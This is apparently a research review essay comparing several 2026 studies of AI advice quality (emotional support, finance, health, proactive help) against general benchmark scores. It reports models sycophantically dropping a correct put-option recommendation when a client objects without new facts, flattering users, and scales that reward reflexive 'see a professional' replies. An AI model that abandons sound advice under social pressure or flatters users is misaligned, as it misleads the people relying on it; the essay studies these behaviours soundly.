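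GPT-5.4 regained 1.71 points, which left it 0.65 below GPT-4.1. The other families mostly held steady or improved from one generation to the next. The drop looks more like a problem with one release than a trend.

It also isn't clear how well advice restraint scores reflect the quality of a model's advice. A model with poor restraint might list coping strategies for someone who has just lost a parent and doesn't want them, but still answer very well when asked whether to sell the parent's house. The AI judges' scores may not reflect what people care about, either. On 64 real support conversations, they correlated at only about 0.40 with the participants' own ratings, and agreement was 0.15 on a measure that handles tied ratings better.

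### Better at spotting a crisis, freer with advice

Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested the complaint behind the GPT-4o protests, that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. They compared GPT-4o with two small models: GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, which reasons before it answers. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scripts of ten user messages each, on subjects such as bereavement, burnout and panic attacks. The user's messages stayed the same whatever the model replied. They ran each script five times with each model, and an AI judge scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

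| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | < 0.001 |
| Weighted overall score | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 | 0.582 |

The "advice safety" scale, on which the newer models scored lower, measures something narrower than the quality of advice. Models score well by avoiding harmful advice and by leaving some questions to professionals, so a model that told everyone to see a doctor would do very well. GPT-4o's replies tended in that direction, and Keeman and Keeman describe it as reliably cautious. The newer models engaged more often when users asked what to do, and the judge took off marks when it rated a reply as going too far. We can't tell from the scores how often the advice was wrong and how often it was sensible but should have come from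 a professional.

Two of the 14 scripts also account for more than half of the fall in advice safety from GPT-4o to GPT-5-mini. The score dropped from 9.68 to 7.64 in the script about panic attacks, and from 7.58 to 6.46 in one where a manipulative user pressed for medical advice. Averaged over all 14 scripts, those two drops lower the score by 0.23, out of a total difference of 0.42. This is a reason to be cautious about the small p-values, which were calculated as if each model's 70 conversations were independent. The conversations are the same 14 scripts repeated five times, and a different set of 14 might have given a different result.

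The improvement in crisis detection is probably more important to users. In a script about a distressed 17-year-old with a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average score fell to 3.6 in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini's never went below 7.8. GPT-4o was also much less consistent between conversations. When a user is in danger, failing to notice is usually worse than making one suggestion too many. Keeman and Keeman also give crisis detection more weight, at 30% of the overall score compared with 20% for advice safety.

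The empathy result is less informative than the paper's title implies. The median score was 9.0 for all three models, and scores from a judge that gives almost everything a nine don't show much about which model felt warmer. Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o's replies varied more and that users remembered the best ones. The empathy scores give this idea little support. Their standard deviation was 0.73 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5-mini, but it was highest for o4-mini, at 0.81, and users didn't protest over that model as they did over GPT-4o. Keeman and Keeman respond that few ordinary users ever talked to o4-mini.

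The first author founded the company that built the AI judge, and no human experts scored the replies as a check. The comparison is also between GPT-4o, a flagship model in its day, and a small member of the GPT-5 family, so it can't show how the full GPT-5 would have done.

### Two tests that newer models won

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, mainly studied people. They had 968 Americans try to comfort an AI character who had, for example, lost a job or learned that a relative had cancer. For comparison, they had four models play the comforter in 100 conversations each. An AI judge rated six behaviours from 1 to 5. The score is the total for three good behaviours (encouraging the other person to say more, validating their feelings and showing understanding) minus the total for three bad ones (giving unsolicited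 advice, turning the conversation to oneself and dismissing feelings), so it ranges from −12 to 12.

GPT-4o scored 8.57, GPT-5.1 scored 11.27 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 11.58. The 2.7-point gap between the two OpenAI models is nearly as large as the 2.9 points human participants gained from a session of AI coaching.

A separate experiment suggests how often people would notice such a gap. The researchers showed 150 raters pairs of conversations and asked which was more empathic. Raters chose the higher-scoring conversation 51% of the time when the scores were one point apart, 73% at five points and 93% at ten. The curve that the researchers fitted to these choices gives about 57% for a gap of 2.7 points. Their summary gives a higher figure, about two-thirds for 2.9 points. Either way, most people would probably notice the difference only some of the time. These figures may not carry over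 to models, because humans did the comforting in the conversations the raters read.

Huang and colleagues found that GPT-5 had a habit of giving unsolicited advice, but GPT-5.1 can't have given much, because it lost only 0.73 of a possible 12 points across all six behaviours. OpenAI may have corrected the habit by then. The role may also have helped, because the comforter's task was to offer empathic support, which is close to the instruction that stopped the habit in GPT-5.

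The models scored high, but their messages resembled one another far more than the human participants' did, because each model kept using similar phrases and tactics. A judge that reads one conversation at a time wouldn't penalize this repetition, but it might bother a person who came back every week.

*When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder test. Eight experienced counsellors first talked to several Chinese chatbots while playing difficult clients, drawing on their own practice. They complained that the chatbots offered a little empathy and then rushed into advice, repeated stock phrases and agreed too readily. From these sessions, the researchers built a simulated user that gives short answers, hides things and rejects suggestions. Its mood also has a 30% chance of getting worse at each turn. The researchers ran 17 systems through 50 cases in Chinese,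 with up to 20 turns each, and had an AI judge, Qwen3-Max, score the conversations on 14 five-point scales.

GPT-5.4 beat GPT-4o on all 14 scales, and every difference was statistically significant. It scored 2.02 on helpfulness, against 1.44 for GPT-4o. The gaps were wider for adapting to the user (3.02 against 1.46) and avoiding repetition (3.46 against 1.64). Neither model improved the user's mood much, with GPT-5.4 scoring 1.52 and GPT-4o 1.08 on a scale that starts at 1. The simulated user was meant to be nearly impossible to cheer up, and low scores leave little room for a gap between the models. The published figures imply that helpfulness scores with a cooperative simulated user were about 4.8 for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for GPT-4o.

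One of the conversations illustrates what the better scores reflect. The user brushes aside GPT-5.4's opening question and asks for something concrete. The model replies that it misjudged what the user needed, and suggests specific things to say to their mother. When the user objects that none of this would work on her, GPT-5.4 stops adding suggestions and proposes that the user aim to set boundaries instead of trying to persuade her. This is recognisably good advising, and few of the other comparisons give a model the chance to do it.

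The counsellors didn't rate either GPT model, so the result depends on the AI judge. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such judges may overvalue fluent, well-organised replies and miss failures that a counsellor would catch. They also trained a small Qwen model, with about four billion parameters, on support conversations that GPT-5.4 had helped to generate. The best version scored higher than GPT-4o on all 14 scales. Good examples may be enough to teach a small model to handle difficult people, or the model may have learned a style that the judge scores highly. In either case, a model can score higher on this test without the broad gains that raise benchmark results.

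### Why the results differ

| Study | Judge | Material | Quality scored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subasic and colleagues | People | One turn beside a writer's | Resemblance, reasonableness | GPT-4o below GPT-3.5, GPT-5 above both |
| Huang and colleagues | AI | Short conversation | Advice restraint | GPT-5 well below GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 slightly below |
| Keeman and Keeman | AI | Ten-turn script | Crisis detection, advice safety | GPT-5-mini above GPT-4o on the first, below on the second |
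| Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues | AI | Conversation | Making someone feel heard | GPT-5.1 above GPT-4o |
| Yang and colleagues | AI | Up to 20 turns | Fourteen aspects of support | GPT-5.4 above GPT-4o |

The simplest explanation is timing. The results that count against newer models mostly involve the first GPT-5 models, from August 2025, while the clear improvements involve GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI says that users' feedback about GPT-4o shaped the models that followed GPT-5, so some recovery would not be surprising. Only Huang and colleagues gave GPT-5 and a later OpenAI model the same test, and they found a dip followed by a partial recovery. The other studies differ in too many ways to confirm that pattern.

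The results may depend as much on who judges the responses as on which model is newer. In the Reddit study and Surge AI's test, people rated GPT-4o about level with GPT-5 or slightly ahead. UPHELD's annotators scored GPT-5 clearly higher than GPT-4o, but for resembling a scriptwriter. The large leads that newer models have over GPT-4o in emotional support come from AI judges. UPHELD is the only comparison in which people and AI judges scored the same turns by GPT-4o and GPT-5, and their scores matched only loosely. Both groups were mostly judging resemblance, so it's hard to say which judges advice better. People who ask the question themselves can also object to things that a judge might count as validation. GPT-4o told one of Surge AI's evaluators that merely thinking about a step showed bravery, and the evaluator felt that the flattery was "not needed".

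Which model is better may also depend on who is using it. The research company Prolific built its HUMAINE evaluation on that assumption. To learn which models suit which people, it had more than 20,000 participants from 22 demographic groups give feedback on their conversations with leading models.

GPT-4o also seems to do worse as conversations get longer. Its biggest weaknesses compared with GPT-5.4 include repeating itself and failing to change course. Raters in the Reddit study would have missed both because they saw only single replies, where neither can show up much. People with real problems often write back to a chatbot, so the longer tests are more realistic in this respect, even though the user's messages came from a simulation or a fixed script.

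Longer answers can lower a model's score in one study and raise it in another, even when the advice is the same. UPHELD's annotators had instructions to mark down wordy turns, which lowered GPT-4o's score. In the Reddit study's editing experiment, raters ranked the longest replies best overall. None of the five studies compared the models at matched lengths.

The hardest difference to overcome is in what the studies count as a good response. Three of them take off marks for advice that nobody asked for or that a professional should give. Those standards are reasonable for comforting someone or keeping them safe, but a model could meet them by giving hardly any advice. None of the five studies checked whether a recommendation was right for the person who asked. UPHELD comes closest, with conversations such as one about a student who can't decide between internships, but it gives a recommendation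 full marks for content only if the scriptwriter made the same one.

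## Across many models, how closely do advice scores follow other benchmark scores?

Across many models, advice scores follow other benchmark scores only loosely. In pairwise comparisons of 20 models, the model with the higher mathematics score also received the higher grade for financial advice in 71% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The scores follow each other more closely among models that one developer released at about the same time. This suggests that general ability improves advice, but that a developer's choices about how a model should answer can have a larger effect.

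### How PersonaChatBench scores a conversation

*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) had the 20 models help simulated users with 806 tasks in health, coding, mathematics, finance, customer service and travel. Another model, usually GPT-6 Luna, played the users from private cards that described, for instance, a newcomer to finance who wants plain language, or a sceptic who wants reasons. These simulated users may not behave as people do. Several users brought each task, so the researchers could see how much the results depended on who was asking.

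Every conversation could receive two separate scores. The first is for the task, and each field has its own way of scoring it:

- in coding, the final program must pass a set of tests
- in mathematics, the model acts as a tutor and must end with a correct, properly argued solution
- in customer service, the model must reach the outcome that a written policy requires
- in finance, the model earns points from a rubric written by experts
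- in health, the model plays the doctor and earns credit for covering the points that a good doctor would ask about

The finance score is the closest of these to advice quality, measured by expert criteria. The health score reflects only how fully a model takes a patient's history, not the quality of its recommendations. Travel has its own task score, which the researchers exclude from the main comparison because it penalises a model for letting the traveller put off a decision.

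The second score measures how well the model meets the user's needs, such as a short answer or an explanation without jargon. A need counts only if the user voices it and the model then has a chance to respond. An AI judge gives each need 1 if it is satisfied, 0.5 if it is partly satisfied and 0 otherwise, and the score is the average of these marks, scaled to 100.

One simulated client, a founder with about $10 million to invest, wanted replies of about 150 words, with the answer first and the important caveats kept. GPT-5.5 opened with a plan of more than 1,600 words. When the client complained, it sent another 750 words. The judge gave it 0 for brevity, 0.5 for putting the answer first and 1 for keeping the caveats, which average to a needs score of 50 out of 100. The same conversation earned 69 of 77 points, or 89.6%, on the expert rubric.

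A model's overall task score is the plain average of its results in the five main fields: health, coding, mathematics, finance and customer service. For GPT-6 Sol, with the fields in that order, the score is (41.00 + 93.29 + 95.40 + 36.00 + 82.23) / 5 = 69.58. Qwen 3.8 27B has almost the same average, 69.71, but it scored higher in finance (45.36) and health (54.22), so the averages would not help someone choose between the two for financial advice.

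### Mathematics against finance and health

The published scores are enough to calculate how closely scores in different fields are correlated. A correlation of 0 means that two scores have no linear relation across the models. The last column leaves out Muse Glimmer 30B and MiniMax M3, which have by far the lowest mathematics scores.

| Mathematics score compared with | All 20 models | Without the two weakest |
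|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Finance, expert rubric | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Finance, client's needs | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Health, history-taking | −0.03 | 0.46 |

Mathematics and coding scores rise together, as they do in Epoch AI's index. Scores on the finance rubric follow mathematics scores much less closely. The correlation is 0.55, so mathematics scores account for about 30% (0.55 squared) of the variation in financial advice scores. With only twenty models, the standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation is wide, from 0.14 to 0.80. It probably understates the uncertainty, because it treats the models as unrelated when several are from the same model family.

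The health result looks more striking, but it depends almost entirely on two models. MiniMax M3 and Muse Glimmer scored about 81 and 82 in mathematics, while every other model scored at least 88. Yet they ranked first and third at taking a patient's history. Without them, the correlation between mathematics and health scores rises from about zero to 0.46. These scores therefore don't show that mathematical ability is unrelated to skill at questioning a patient.

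GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have the opposite effect, because they did well in mathematics and very badly in health and finance. Leaving them out too raises the correlation with mathematics to 0.63 for finance and 0.72 for health. These figures show how much a correlation across 20 models can depend on four of them. They aren't better estimates than the first ones, since nobody should choose which models to drop after seeing the results.

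### Two successors to GPT-5.6 Sol

Three OpenAI models show what can lie behind a loose correlation.

| Score | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 92.29 | 97.29 | 93.29 |
| Mathematics | 95.18 | 98.74 | 95.40 |
| Finance, expert rubric | 50.60 | 50.56 | 36.00 |
| Finance, client's needs | 85.25 | 89.98 | 88.84 |
| Finance conversations that passed both tests (%) | 23.6 | 32.9 | 12.8 |

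The names are a little misleading, because GPT-6 Sol is probably a tier below GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents Astra as the most intelligent model in the world, and OpenAI compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that 5.6 Sol was the previous top model. GPT-6 Sol scored below Astra in all five main fields. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra is therefore a fairer test of progress than comparing it with GPT-6 Sol.

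Astra gained five points in coding and none on the finance rubric, but its financial advice did improve, because it was better at giving clients what they asked for. The last row of the table gives the share of conversations in which a model earned at least half of the rubric points and also met every need marked as critical. Astra did this in 32.9% of conversations, compared with 23.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

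The way Deng and colleagues chose the finance questions may also have hidden some progress. They started with 361 questions and kept 97 on which the scores of both GPT-5.6 Sol and an early run of Astra varied widely from one client to another. This would have excluded any question that Astra had learned to answer well for every client.

GPT-6 Sol scored 14.6 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on the finance rubric, while its needs score was higher. Its clients were slightly more likely to get the kind of reply they wanted but much less likely to get the advice an expert would have given. Demanding clients don't explain the drop, because GPT-6 Sol also scored lower with a neutral client who had no special needs (34.2, against 48.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol).

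### Does the rubric reward longer answers?

In the finance test, the median length of a model's first reply ranged from 268 words for GPT-6 Sol to 749 for MiniMax M3. Across the 18 models that had the same simulated client and judge, first-reply length had a correlation of 0.62 with the rubric score.

This is partly because most rubric items give credit if the model mentions a point anywhere in the conversation, so a model that writes more has more chances to score. Longer conversations also help. Clients with a persona kept asking questions after neutral clients had left, and their conversations scored about two points higher. Nearly all of that gain came from items that credit a mention, and only 0.2 points came from items that judge the model's final recommendation.

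Length doesn't explain everything, though. MiniMax M3 wrote the most and scored only 43.10. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol both averaged 2.1 replies per conversation, so the number of replies can't explain the gap between them. GPT-6 Sol also left out some things that mattered a good deal.

In one case, an adviser in Sydney asks about a client who expects to die within weeks. The client wants to divide some shares and an investment property equally between two children, with as little tax as possible. GPT-6 Sol recommended, in 106 words, that the executor sell everything and split the proceeds. It didn't mention that the sale would trigger capital gains tax, and it earned 5 of 109 points. But the simulated adviser thanked it for a clear choice, and the judge marked every need as satisfied.

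Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered the same question in 904 words, then wrote another 395 when the adviser asked which option it would choose. It recommended leaving each child half of every asset and earned all 109 points. The adviser understood the recommendation but said there was still too much detail to use quickly, and Sonnet failed to meet the need for brevity.

Sonnet gives clearly better advice on tax, which the question asked about, but its answer is too long. Deng and colleagues found 196 cases like this, in which GPT-6 Sol met the client's critical needs but failed the advice test, while a wordier model passed the test without meeting those needs. A researcher would have to compare the two models' answers at matched lengths to find out how much of GPT-6 Sol's 14.6-point loss comes from brevity and how much from worse judgement about what to include.

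### Advice that passes the rubric and fails the client

A good rubric score is weak evidence that the client got a usable answer. For each of the 18 models, Deng and colleagues took the conversations that earned at least half of the rubric points and calculated the share that failed a critical need. The median share was 74%, with a range from 38% for GPT-6 Astra to 90% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Models with higher rubric scores did no better. The models' rankings on the two kinds of score were nearly unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.13.

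The 74% is high partly because the standard is strict. A conversation fails if the model only partly satisfies one critical need, and a model that writes one short reply and then returns to long ones gets partial credit at most. For some clients, a program checks replies against a limit of about 150 words, though a person might not mind 180.

OpenAI's models also took the first six places for needs in finance, but an OpenAI model was both the client and the judge. Those models had the shortest conversations too, so the researchers can't tell whether the judge was biased towards them. The possible bias matters less when comparing OpenAI models with each other, as in the table above.

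Many of these failures would probably remain under a looser standard. The founder with $10 million asked for something shorter and got 750 words, which isn't brief by any reasonable standard.

### Dropping good advice when the client objects

Meeting a client's needs can also make the advice worse. In another finance question, an oil producer worries about large losses if the price of oil falls. A bank has offered a product to protect against this, and the producer wants to know what the product is. The expert answer is a put option, which gives the producer the right to sell oil at a fixed price even if the market price falls below it.

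GPT-6 Astra first gave that answer. The client, playing a confident contrarian, said they weren't convinced and asked what evidence suggested a put option in particular, but offered no new facts. Astra said its answer had been too specific and changed it to "an oil-price hedging derivative", which does little more than restate the question. Its rubric score was 53.4, compared with 64.8 for the neutral client who had left after the first answer. The judge gave it full marks for the client's needs.

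Seventeen of the 18 models named the put option to the neutral client, and 16 of those withdrew it when the contrarian objected. Forwards, futures and swaps also protect against a falling price, so the withdrawal is defensible. But a good adviser would have explained that a put option best fits the client's goal of protection from big losses.

The same thing happened in other questions. Models lost 14.9% of the rubric items they had already earned for their recommendations when clients were sceptical or contrarian, compared with 5.9% for the other four shared types of client. Inconsistency in the judge accounts for some of the loss, roughly 4% to 6%. The difference between the two groups was 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.3 to 12.4), and it was in the same direction for all 18 models.

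This is close to sycophancy, but it is harder to spot because the model sounds careful instead of flattering. Someone who reads only the last reply might well think it is the more honest one. It also happened with models that scored above 90 in mathematics, so a high math score does not prevent it.

### Help that the user didn't request

Advisers are often most useful when they bring up something the client hasn't thought of. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on this in 198 scripted dialogues with simulated users. It scored three kinds of unrequested help: picking up on a single detail early in a conversation, combining several details later, and adding something useful once the user has said the task is done.

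In one dialogue, the user has finished planning an event and mentions loading the car after work the next day. One reply wishes them a safe drive. A better one suggests packing in reverse order, so that the things they need first come out first.

Scores for the first two kinds of help closely followed scores on standard benchmarks. Their average correlations with six tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and following instructions were 0.80 and 0.86, about as high as the tests' correlations with one another. For help after the task was done, the average correlation was only 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.71).

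Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight model, is the clearest exception. It beat GPT-5.5 by 4.6 points on one coding benchmark and trailed it by only 1.8 points on another and 3.6 on the AIME mathematics competition. But it passed just 7.4% of the tests set after the task was done, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.5. It also scored below GPT-4o, which it beat on all six standard tests.

The size of GPT-5.5's advantage depends on the judge. Its lead over the second-best model was 25.5 points when GPT-5.4 was the judge, but 8.2 with Claude Opus 4.7 and 5.0 with Kimi-K2.6 itself. Fourteen of the 16 models also passed fewer than 20% of these tests, and scores bunched near the bottom tend to correlate less with other scores.

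The low scores seem to reflect how models answer by default more than a lack of ability. When Harfi and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the criteria before it answered, people preferred its new replies to its usual ones in 80% of 144 comparisons, not counting ties.

But more unrequested help isn't always better. Huang and colleagues deducted points for advice that a grieving or lonely user hadn't asked for, so a model trained to do well on ProactBench might do worse on their test. Neither benchmark tests whether a model can tell a user who wants unrequested help, such as someone packing a car, from one who doesn't, such as someone mourning a parent.

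### Helping people to think for themselves

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) asked whether models treat people in ways that are good for them. They scored ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations on 809 criteria, each describing a helpful or harmful behaviour. The models showed the helpful behaviours in 68.7% of cases and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%.

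The models did worst at supporting learning. They showed the desired behaviour, such as guiding a student towards their own solution, in only 45.9% of cases, and avoided the undesired behaviour, such as doing the work for the student, in 16.3%. Support for a user's agency was also weak, at 56.0% and 43.9% on the same two measures.

PersonaChatBench found something similar among models that are excellent at mathematics. Some of its students wanted a hint so that they could try the next step themselves, and others wanted a worked example. All 20 models were better at giving worked examples than hints. When asked for a hint about adding up the multiples of 3 between 100 and 200, GPT-6 Luna set up the whole sum and left the student only the arithmetic. It got full marks for the task because its mathematics was correct.

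In one ImpactBench conversation, a user is choosing between a steady job with few prospects and a better one in another city. GPT-5.6 Terra first offers a way to compare the two. After the user gets frustrated and demands a definite answer, it tells them to turn down the offer, then admits it had been too certain. This counts as a failure on ImpactBench because the model made the choice for the user.

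That is reasonable here, since Terra didn't have good grounds for its certainty. But many people who ask for advice want a recommendation, and PersonaChatBench includes a type of client who wants exactly one. A model could lose marks on one benchmark for a reply that would earn marks on the other. The ImpactBench users were also unusually persistent. Expert reviewers found that users put significant or extreme pressure on the model in 71% of sampled conversations, so the pass rates are probably lower than they would be in everyday use.

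Archiwaranguprok and colleagues compared each benchmark within ImpactBench with the rest, but didn't compare their results with tests of mathematics or coding. For helpful behaviour, the median rank correlation was 0.73, so models that did well in one area mostly did well in others. The financial benchmark was the exception, at −0.57. It has only 54 conversations per model for helpful behaviour, and two models beat GPT-5.6 Terra by five conversations, so much of the negative correlation could be noise.

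### From developer access to the chatbot

Most people use a chatbot through its website or app, while researchers usually test models through an API. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent the same questions both ways to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They used nine benchmarks, turned off web search and memory where they could, and sent the two copies of each question within seconds of each other.

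Scores averaged 3.4 points higher through the API. For GPT-5.4 Thinking the gap was 4.6 points, about the same as the average difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 when both ran through the API. The models also ranked differently on the two routes, with an average rank correlation of 0.52. Much of this difference came from benchmarks on which the models scored nearly the same. The correlation was 0.11 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge where all of them scored between about 92% and 96%, compared with 0.96 on another knowledge test where scores ran from about 12% to 63%.

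None of the nine benchmarks measures the quality of advice, but one comes fairly close. The model reads someone's account of a moral dispute, then a second version in which right and wrong are reversed. A model that sides with the writer both times is being sycophantic. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better on this test through the API than in the chatbot, and the faster version of Gemini 3 Flash scored 19 points better. If that holds more widely, studies that use the API could make chatbots look less sycophantic than they are.

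Wang and colleagues couldn't confirm that each company ran exactly the same model behind its chatbot and its API. Adding publicly circulated versions of the chatbots' hidden instructions to the API requests didn't close the gap in accuracy, so they don't know what causes it.

### Two models that tie on an index

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score roughly the same on Epoch AI's index. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave them and four other models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reports that Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable, and that no model fully met the standard on any task.

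These tasks were research and analysis, not personal advice, but like advice, they have no answer key. The models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble telling which findings were important, and these weaknesses would matter in an adviser too.

Earlier versions of the two models differ in a similar way on PersonaChatBench. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics and coding but trailed it by 6.6 points on the finance rubric. Two tests are not enough to establish a pattern, and Epoch AI's tasks come from a single organisation.

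### The case for general ability

A correlation of 0.55 is not small, and the true relation may be stronger. Fifteen of the 20 models in PersonaChatBench scored above 90 in mathematics, which leaves little room for better models to stand out. Random error in the finance scores also lowers the correlation. A harder mathematics test and a larger, less selective set of finance questions might well show a closer match. ProactBench also supports a stronger relation, because scores on two of its three kinds of unrequested help closely follow standard benchmark scores.

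The best evidence for general ability comes from comparing models within a family. The four Claude models fall in exactly the same order on both scores:

| Model | Mathematics | Finance, expert rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.63 | 64.64 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 96.43 | 57.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 95.33 | 52.30 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 90.38 | 37.64 |

Opus 5.5 had an advantage because it ran at a higher reasoning setting and with a different simulated client and judge. The other three all ran under the same conditions and still fall in order. The three GPT-6 models also fall in order, as do the two GPT-5.6 models, the two Qwen models and the two Gemini models.

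Models from the same family and generation have probably had similar post-training, so they are likely to share traits such as answer length. When those traits are roughly constant, the more capable model's advice scores higher. This ordering no longer holds when the traits change. For example, GPT-6 Sol is slightly better at mathematics than GPT-5.6 Sol but scores much lower on the finance rubric, so a loss of mathematical ability can't explain the lower score.

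## What happens when people use a high-scoring model to make decisions?

In an Oxford trial with 1,298 people, those who used high-scoring models to decide what to do about medical symptoms chose no better than those who used a search engine or another of their usual sources. Yet the same models did well when researchers gave them the full details of each case. Evidence from outside medicine is more mixed. People answered exam questions better with a model's help than alone. Most people followed a model's advice about their own lives, but on average they were no happier afterward than people who had chatted about hobbies instead.

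Advice can fail to help in three ways. The person may not tell the model enough, may not understand or use the reply, or may follow the advice without benefiting from it. A more capable model would probably help more with some of these than with others.

### The Oxford trial

For the trial in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone falls ill in everyday life. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the right action, choosing from self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms, and the researchers combined the lists into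 an answer key.

The participants, adults in Britain, imagined themselves in the scenario, chose an action and named the conditions they thought relevant. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three models (GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it replies) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers between August and October 2024.

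| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer included one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

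The control group did better than all three chatbot groups at naming relevant conditions. Its members named one roughly 45% of the time, and their odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high as the chatbot users' (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13).

Choosing the right action matters more than naming the condition, because someone with bleeding around the brain can go to hospital without knowing what it is called. The groups chose the right action about equally often. The overall rate was 43%, compared with 20% for guessing, and participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. With 600 answers per group, the trial could have missed a true difference of up to about seven percentage points between the GPT-4o and control groups, so a modest benefit or harm remains possible.

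The fall in accuracy at naming conditions, from 94.9% (the average for the three models alone) to under 34.5%, probably exaggerates the problem. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, which favours longer answers. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and the models may well have named more when the researchers asked them directly. For the choice of action, where everyone gave a single answer, accuracy fell much less, from an average of 56.3% to about 43%. Participants who copied the models' choices exactly would still have been wrong about 44% of the time.

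### Where the right answers got lost

The models named a relevant condition about 26 percentage points less often when participants described the scenario than when the researchers pasted in the whole text. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and participants' final answers. When a model did name a relevant condition, participants left it out of their answer roughly half the time or more.

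The participants weren't necessarily careless. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were on the list, only slightly more than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, to find out what had gone wrong. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be due to stress, and so got narrow replies. With a sample this small, the true share of incomplete first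 messages could easily be anywhere from a third to 70%.

The models made mistakes too. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant provided more details. Another focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem. One recommended calling part of an American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency line.

Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the most worrying case, which involved two people with the same scenario, a bleed around the brain. Both told GPT-4o about the same symptoms, but one wrote of the "worst headache ever" and the other of a "terrible" headache. GPT-4o correctly told the first to go to hospital, but told the second to lie down in a dark room. It would be unfair to blame the second person for leaving something out, because a doctor who heard about a terrible headache and a stiff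 neck would probably have asked how suddenly the headache began.

Some participants steered the models away from errors. Others relied on poor clues, including one who trusted the answer because the AI "seemed pretty confident". Afterwards, people in the GPT-4o group were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend such models to friends and family for medical purposes, although their own decisions had been no better. A user satisfaction survey would therefore have overstated how much the chatbot had helped them.

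### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues also checked whether medical exam questions would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above 60%, the passing mark for humans, but their scores on a topic were largely uncorrelated with how well participants did on the matching scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the scenario.

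Some of this mismatch is probably noise. MedQA had only six suitable questions about tinnitus and ten about bleeding around the brain, and with six questions a single lucky guess raises the score by 17 percentage points. The comparison is also mostly between topics rather than models, and three models from about the same period provide little evidence of what a far better model would do. Still, when tested without users, GPT-4o chose the right action 16 percentage points more often than Llama 3, and neither model's users chose detectably better than the control group.

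The researchers then replaced the participants with simulated patients, played by GPT-4o. The simulated patients did better than the real participants, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right action 57.3% of the time. They also varied much less than real people given the same scenario and the same model. The researchers ran each combination of model and scenario ten times, and in 26 of the 30 combinations the simulated patients chose the right action either every time or never.

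The simulation also could not show which scenarios people would find hard. In scenarios where the simulated patients scored ten points higher on choosing an action, participants scored only two or three points higher, and the two groups' scores for naming conditions were unrelated. PersonaChatBench and most of the tests of emotional support also relied on simulated users. Their simulations are newer and in some cases much more detailed, but a model's success with them is weaker evidence than success with people.

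### Invented symptoms and old models

One objection to the trial is that nobody in it was ill. A person with a real headache can answer new questions about it, while a participant could only reread the scenario. Real pain also gives people a stronger reason to make the right decision than a £2.25 payment does. But the scenarios described symptoms that a real patient would have had to notice and put into words. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

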